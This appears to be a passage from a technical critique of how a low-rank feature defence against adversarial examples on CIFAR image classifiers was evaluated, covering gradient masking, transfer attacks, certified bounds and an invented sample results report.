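The stopping rule may not explain the whole difference, because the error rate also changed, and that change can be enough by itself. Stopping on success does make an attack stronger, as Sanyal and colleagues showed with their cumulative accuracy.

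Suppose four pictures have their nearest errors at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 on an undefended network, and at 2, 4, 15 and 40 on a defended one. An attacker who changes every picture by the same amount needs a change of size 2 to break half of them on the undefended network and 4 on the defended one, a ratio of 2. To break all four, the attacker needs sizes 4 and 40, a ratio of 10. An attack that stops at each picture's own distance gives averages of 2.5 and 15.25, a ratio of about 6 for the same two networks.

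To separate the two effects, an evaluator would have to run both stopping rules at both error rates. The paper includes only two of these four combinations, and those two differ in both stopping rule and error rate.

### Checking the claimed range

The claim of 4 to 11 times rests on these average values of ρ, all for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Undefended | One-layer | Two-layer | Ratios to undefended |
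|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.016 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 10.6 and 11.3 |
| Least-likely class | 0.024 | 0.11 | 0.098 | 4.6 and 4.1 |
| Iterated sign step | 0.021 | 0.060 | 0.076 | 2.9 and 3.6 |

The range fits DeepFool and the least-likely-class attack but leaves out the iterated sign step, which is essentially PGD. The range should be about 3 to 11, based on the printed figures.

The upper end is unreliable too. Sanyal and colleagues also attacked the defended networks with noise computed on the undefended one. With DeepFool, this transferred noise fooled the one-layer network at an average ρ of 0.047 and the two-layer network at 0.055. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that causes an error, yet the changes it returned with full access to the defended networks were more than three times as large as the transferred noise.

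The shorter distances are the better estimates. Based on the lowest average in the paper for each network, the two defended networks needed 2.9 and 3.4 times as much noise as the undefended one. These ratios are not far from the "about twice" of the first experiment. Both could still rise or fall, because a better attack could shorten the distances on any of the three networks.

The paper also lists the ε behind each entry for the least-likely-class attack and the iterated sign step, which allows another check. If no pixel value changes by more than ε, the change has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√n, where n is the number of values. The picture's own length is √n times its root-mean-square value. So for each picture,

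ρ ≤ ε / (root-mean-square pixel value).

For CIFAR-10 images with pixel values from 0 to 1, the root-mean-square value is typically about 0.5, so ε = 0.01 allows an average ρ of roughly 0.02. For the iterated sign step, the paper lists ε = 0.01 for both the undefended and the one-layer network. The undefended network's ρ of 0.021 is consistent with that ε, but the one-layer network's 0.060 is about three times what it allows.

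So one of the two numbers must be wrong or on a different scale. If ε is right, the one-layer network failed at the same ε as the undefended one. If ρ is right, ε was at least about 0.03. The entries for the least-likely-class attack are roughly consistent on a scale of 0 to 1.

### A control with matched noise

In the appendix, Sanyal and colleagues tried to give both kinds of network the same amount of noise. They replaced the final layer of each network with a new linear classifier trained on the network's features. Then they tested whether pictures that had fooled the original network also fooled the new classifier.

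An undefended network fails after very little noise, so stopping at its first error would have made its pictures much easier to classify. The attacks therefore followed the undefended network's gradients but kept adding noise until the picture fooled the one-layer defended network. The new classifier on undefended features got 1% to 4% of these pictures right, depending on the attack. The classifier on one-layer features got 29% to 33% right on pictures made this way, and 35% to 48% on pictures made with the defended network's own gradients.

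Matching the noise improves the comparison but leaves another difference. When such a picture fools the defended network, it has only just crossed that network's decision boundary, but it crossed the undefended network's boundary much earlier and has kept moving past it. A new final layer shifts the boundary slightly, which can easily put a picture that has only just crossed the old one back on the correct side. Some of the gap may therefore come from where the attack stopped.

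The attack also never targeted the new classifiers directly, so all these accuracies could be far too high. A fairer control would attack each new classifier until it misclassifies each picture, then compare how much noise that took.

### Transferred pictures that beat the direct attack

The clearest warning sign is in the main table of accuracies, in the rows for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on CIFAR-10. These are the figures for 20 steps of PGD:

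| ε | Undefended, direct attack | One-layer defence, direct attack | One-layer defence, transferred pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 31.0% | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| 10/255 | 21.8% | 78.1% | 47.5% |
| 16/255 | 7.8% | 77.0% | 28.0% |
| 20/255 | 4.5% | 76.6% | 20.6% |

At ε = 20/255, the attack with full access to the defended network reduced its accuracy to 76.6%. Images made by attacking the undefended network, within the same ε, reduced the defended network's accuracy to 20.6%. An attacker with full access could also have used those images, so the direct attack missed errors, and robust accuracy at this ε is at most 20.6%.

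Carlini treats this pattern as a frequent sign of gradient masking. A badly chosen step size could also produce it, but the effect of enlarging ε gives another reason to suspect masking. When ε rose from 8/255 to 20/255, the defended network's accuracy fell by 1.9 points under the direct attack and by 36.2 points under transferred pictures. The direct attack gained almost nothing from a box two and a half times as wide, so it is probably not getting useful directions from the gradient.

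Sanyal (2021) reprints these results in a doctoral thesis, *Identifying and Exploiting Structures for Reliable Deep Learning*, and explains that the transferred attacks were included to guard against gradient masking. Sanyal nevertheless counts them as further support, because the defended networks still scored higher than the undefended ones. Sanyal highlights the result at 16/255, where the defended network was "nearly 10 times more accurate" than the undefended one (77.0% against 7.8%). The ratio falls to 3.6 if the defended network's accuracy under the transferred attack, 28.0%, is used instead.

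Even this smaller lead is doubtful. The transferred pictures were tailored to the undefended network, so they should fool it more often than any other network. A second undefended network, trained from a different random start, would probably also score above 7.8% on them. Without that second network as a control, the evaluation can't show how much of the lead comes from the defence.

Sanyal and colleagues also compared their low-rank defence with two methods that constrain a network's weights instead of its features. At 20/255 and 20 steps, those two methods scored 18.4% and 18.1% under direct attack, while the low-rank defence scored 76.6%. Using the low-rank defence's transferred-attack score of 20.6% instead cuts its lead from about 58 points to about 2, but the comparison has no transferred-attack scores for the other two methods.

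The true accuracy under attack may be lower than 20.6%, even without a new attack. If the model classified 76.6% of the pictures correctly under the direct attack and 20.6% under the transferred one, the share it classified correctly under both could be anything from 0% to 20.6%. Per-image results would show the exact share.

#### Where the sign does not appear

On ResNet-18, the same defence shows the usual order. At 20/255 and 20 steps, the one-layer version scored 15.7% under direct attack and 23.6% on transferred pictures. On CIFAR-100, with its classes merged into 20 groups, the defended ResNet-50 showed the usual order at 8/255 (38.7% direct, 46.2% transferred) but the reverse at 20/255 (29.8% direct, 20.9% transferred). The check therefore has to cover every network and every ε, because a defence that passes at one setting may fail at another.

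The usual order also doesn't mean that the attack was strong. The undefended ResNet-50's accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 43.1% after 7 steps and 31.0% after 20, so the attack was still far from converged. A competent attack at this ε normally reduces an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to about 0%, as it did for the network that Pintor and colleagues tested.

The paper's second experiment also suggests that the robust accuracy in the main table is too high. The least-likely-class attack with ε = 0.06, or about 15 levels, fooled the one-layer ResNet-18 on over 99% of a sample of test pictures. The main table lists 17.9% accuracy for that design at 16 levels. If both results describe the same trained network, its robust accuracy at 16/255 is below about 1%. They may describe different networks, because an earlier version of the paper has the same noise figures alongside different training settings.

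### What a repeat of the test would have to guess

The paper's text and table list different radii for the PGD test. Sanyal's thesis lists the same four radii as the table, which suggests that the table is right.

The step size is harder to recover. The paper's appendix sets α to 1 for the iterated attacks but that value doesn't fit the results easily on either common pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, seven steps from the clean picture can't reach even the smallest radius, so seven-step accuracy would be identical at all four radii, yet for the undefended ResNet-50 it falls from 43.1% to 28.9%. If they run from 0 to 1, each step would move every pixel with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its allowed range. Either the main table used another step size or a random start, or the attack tested only pictures with nearly every value at its limit.

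The target of the least-likely-class attack is also uncertain, because the paper and the thesis describe it differently. In the paper, the attack picks the least likely class again at each step, whereas the thesis describes a fixed target, the class that was least likely for the original picture.

Accuracy should never rise as ε increases, but it does in two rows. Under a seven-step attack, the undefended ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 scored 37.2%, 34.1%, 29.8% and 34.1% at the four radii. The defended one, on transferred images, scored 52.4%, 48.1%, 42.0% and 48.1%. The thesis prints the same numbers. In both rows the last figure repeats the second, so a copying error is more likely than a failed attack.

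It also repeats the 4-to-11-times claim without adding a stronger attack. A re-test could first run PGD on the defended network, starting from the transferred pictures that already fool it. A loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores would show whether over-confidence was hiding the gradient. Carlini recommends two further tests that take little computation. One is to make the transferred pictures on several source networks at once, including an adversarially trained one. The other is to try a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred pictures, in case following the gradients misses something obvious.

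### What two papers can show together

Readers often have to compare defences that no one has tested side by side. Suppose one paper reports 50% robust accuracy for defence A and another reports 40% for defence B, at the same ε and on the same images. Both figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, so they don't show that A is better.

The protocols can still make one order more plausible. Suppose A scores 40% against the weaker attack and B scores 50% against the stronger one. The stronger attack could only lower A's score, so this is fair evidence that B is the better defence, though a new attack designed for B could still reverse the order.

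Under direct attack at 8/255 and 20 steps, the low-rank ResNet-50 scores 78.5% and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scores 45.8%. The transferred pictures reduce the first score to 56.8%, which is still higher. But those pictures were made for a different network, so 56.8% is a loose upper bound on the low-rank network's robust accuracy. Many researchers have attacked the other network's form of adversarial training, and AutoAttack left a network trained in the same way at 44.0%. These figures therefore don't show that the low-rank defence is more robust, and it is quite possibly less robust.

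#### When a certificate settles the order

A certified lower bound for one defence can prove an order. Let L be the share of pictures on which a certificate proves that defence A is right everywhere within ε, and let U be defence B's accuracy under some valid attack at the same ε. If L is greater than U, then

robust accuracy of B ≤ U < L ≤ robust accuracy of A.

With L = 42% and U = 38% on the same pictures, A is more robust than B on those pictures at that ε. If L is below U, the two values don't show which defence is more robust.

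The certificate for A may cover a larger ε than the attack on B used. If the certificate covers changes up to 8/255 and the attack used only 6/255, the conclusion holds for every ε from 6/255 to 8/255, because B's robust accuracy can't rise as ε grows and A's certificate also covers every smaller ε. If the attack used the larger ε, the conclusion is unproven. Both results must also come from the same pictures, since a gap of 4 points between separate samples of 1,000 could easily be chance.

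Even related methods can be hard to compare if they use different norms. *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (Awasthi, Jain and colleagues, 2020) uses low-rank structure in the data to improve certified guarantees in ℓ2, while Sanyal and colleagues ran their PGD attacks in ℓ∞. For a CIFAR-10 picture, a certificate for ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255, so it guarantees nothing about accuracy at 8/255.

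### A model results row

The following invented report compares two deterministic defences. A rounds its internal features to a few fixed values, and B uses adversarial training. The note above the results would read:

The comparison uses the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures and limits the ℓ∞ size of changes to pixel values, measured on a scale of 0 to 1 before normalisation. The code measures every change before counting it. The common attack is PGD, which lowers the true class's score minus the highest other score, with step size α = ε/4 and up to T = 200 steps per run. One run starts from the clean picture and four from random points. The attack on each picture stops at the first error and uses at most 2,005 queries. A picture is broken if the classifier gets the clean picture, or any permitted picture on any run, wrong; otherwise it survives. The adaptive attack makes five runs of 1,000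 steps on each defence, with at most 10,005 queries per picture. For A, it replaces the rounding with a smooth function in the backward pass; adding noise to A's features did not help. For B, it uses cross-entropy; targeting each wrong class did not help.

The first table gives accuracy under the common attack, with the mean number of queries per picture at 8/255:

| | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Mean queries |
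|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 88.0% | 80.3% | 71.5% | 51.2% | 19.4% | 1,049 |
| Defence B | 85.0% | 77.9% | 69.6% | 49.5% | 18.1% | 1,007 |

The second table covers convergence and the other attacks, all at 8/255. The columns for T use only the run that starts from the clean picture. The transferred pictures were made by attacking an undefended network, and the gradient-free attack is allowed 5,000 queries.

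| | T = 20 | T = 100 | T = 200 | T = 400 | Transferred | Gradient-free | Adaptive | Survived every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 58.3% | 53.4% | 52.6% | 52.5% | 74.1% | 55.8% | 46.1% | 45.7% |
| Defence B | 50.9% | 50.1% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 72.8% | 57.2% | 49.3% | 49.1% |

Under the common attack, A leads B at every ε. The adaptive attack lowers A by 5 points and B by almost nothing at 8/255, which puts B ahead. It was not run at other values of ε, so there is no evidence that the order reverses there too. The comparison should use the last column, which counts only the pictures that no attack broke.

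The evaluator also releases a file with one line per picture, listing the attacks that succeeded on it and the smallest successful change. Of the pictures, 426 survived on both defences, 31 only on A and 65 only on B. The 426 shared survivors don't affect the difference, so its standard error is about 1.0 point, compared with 2.2 if the two defences had faced separate samples. B's lead of 3.4 points therefore has a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 5.3 points, whereas the two accuracies alone could not have ruled out chance.

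The interval accounts only for the choice of pictures, not for untried attacks. The evaluator can therefore write that B withstood these attacks on more pictures than A at 8/255, and should add that neither defence has a certificate.
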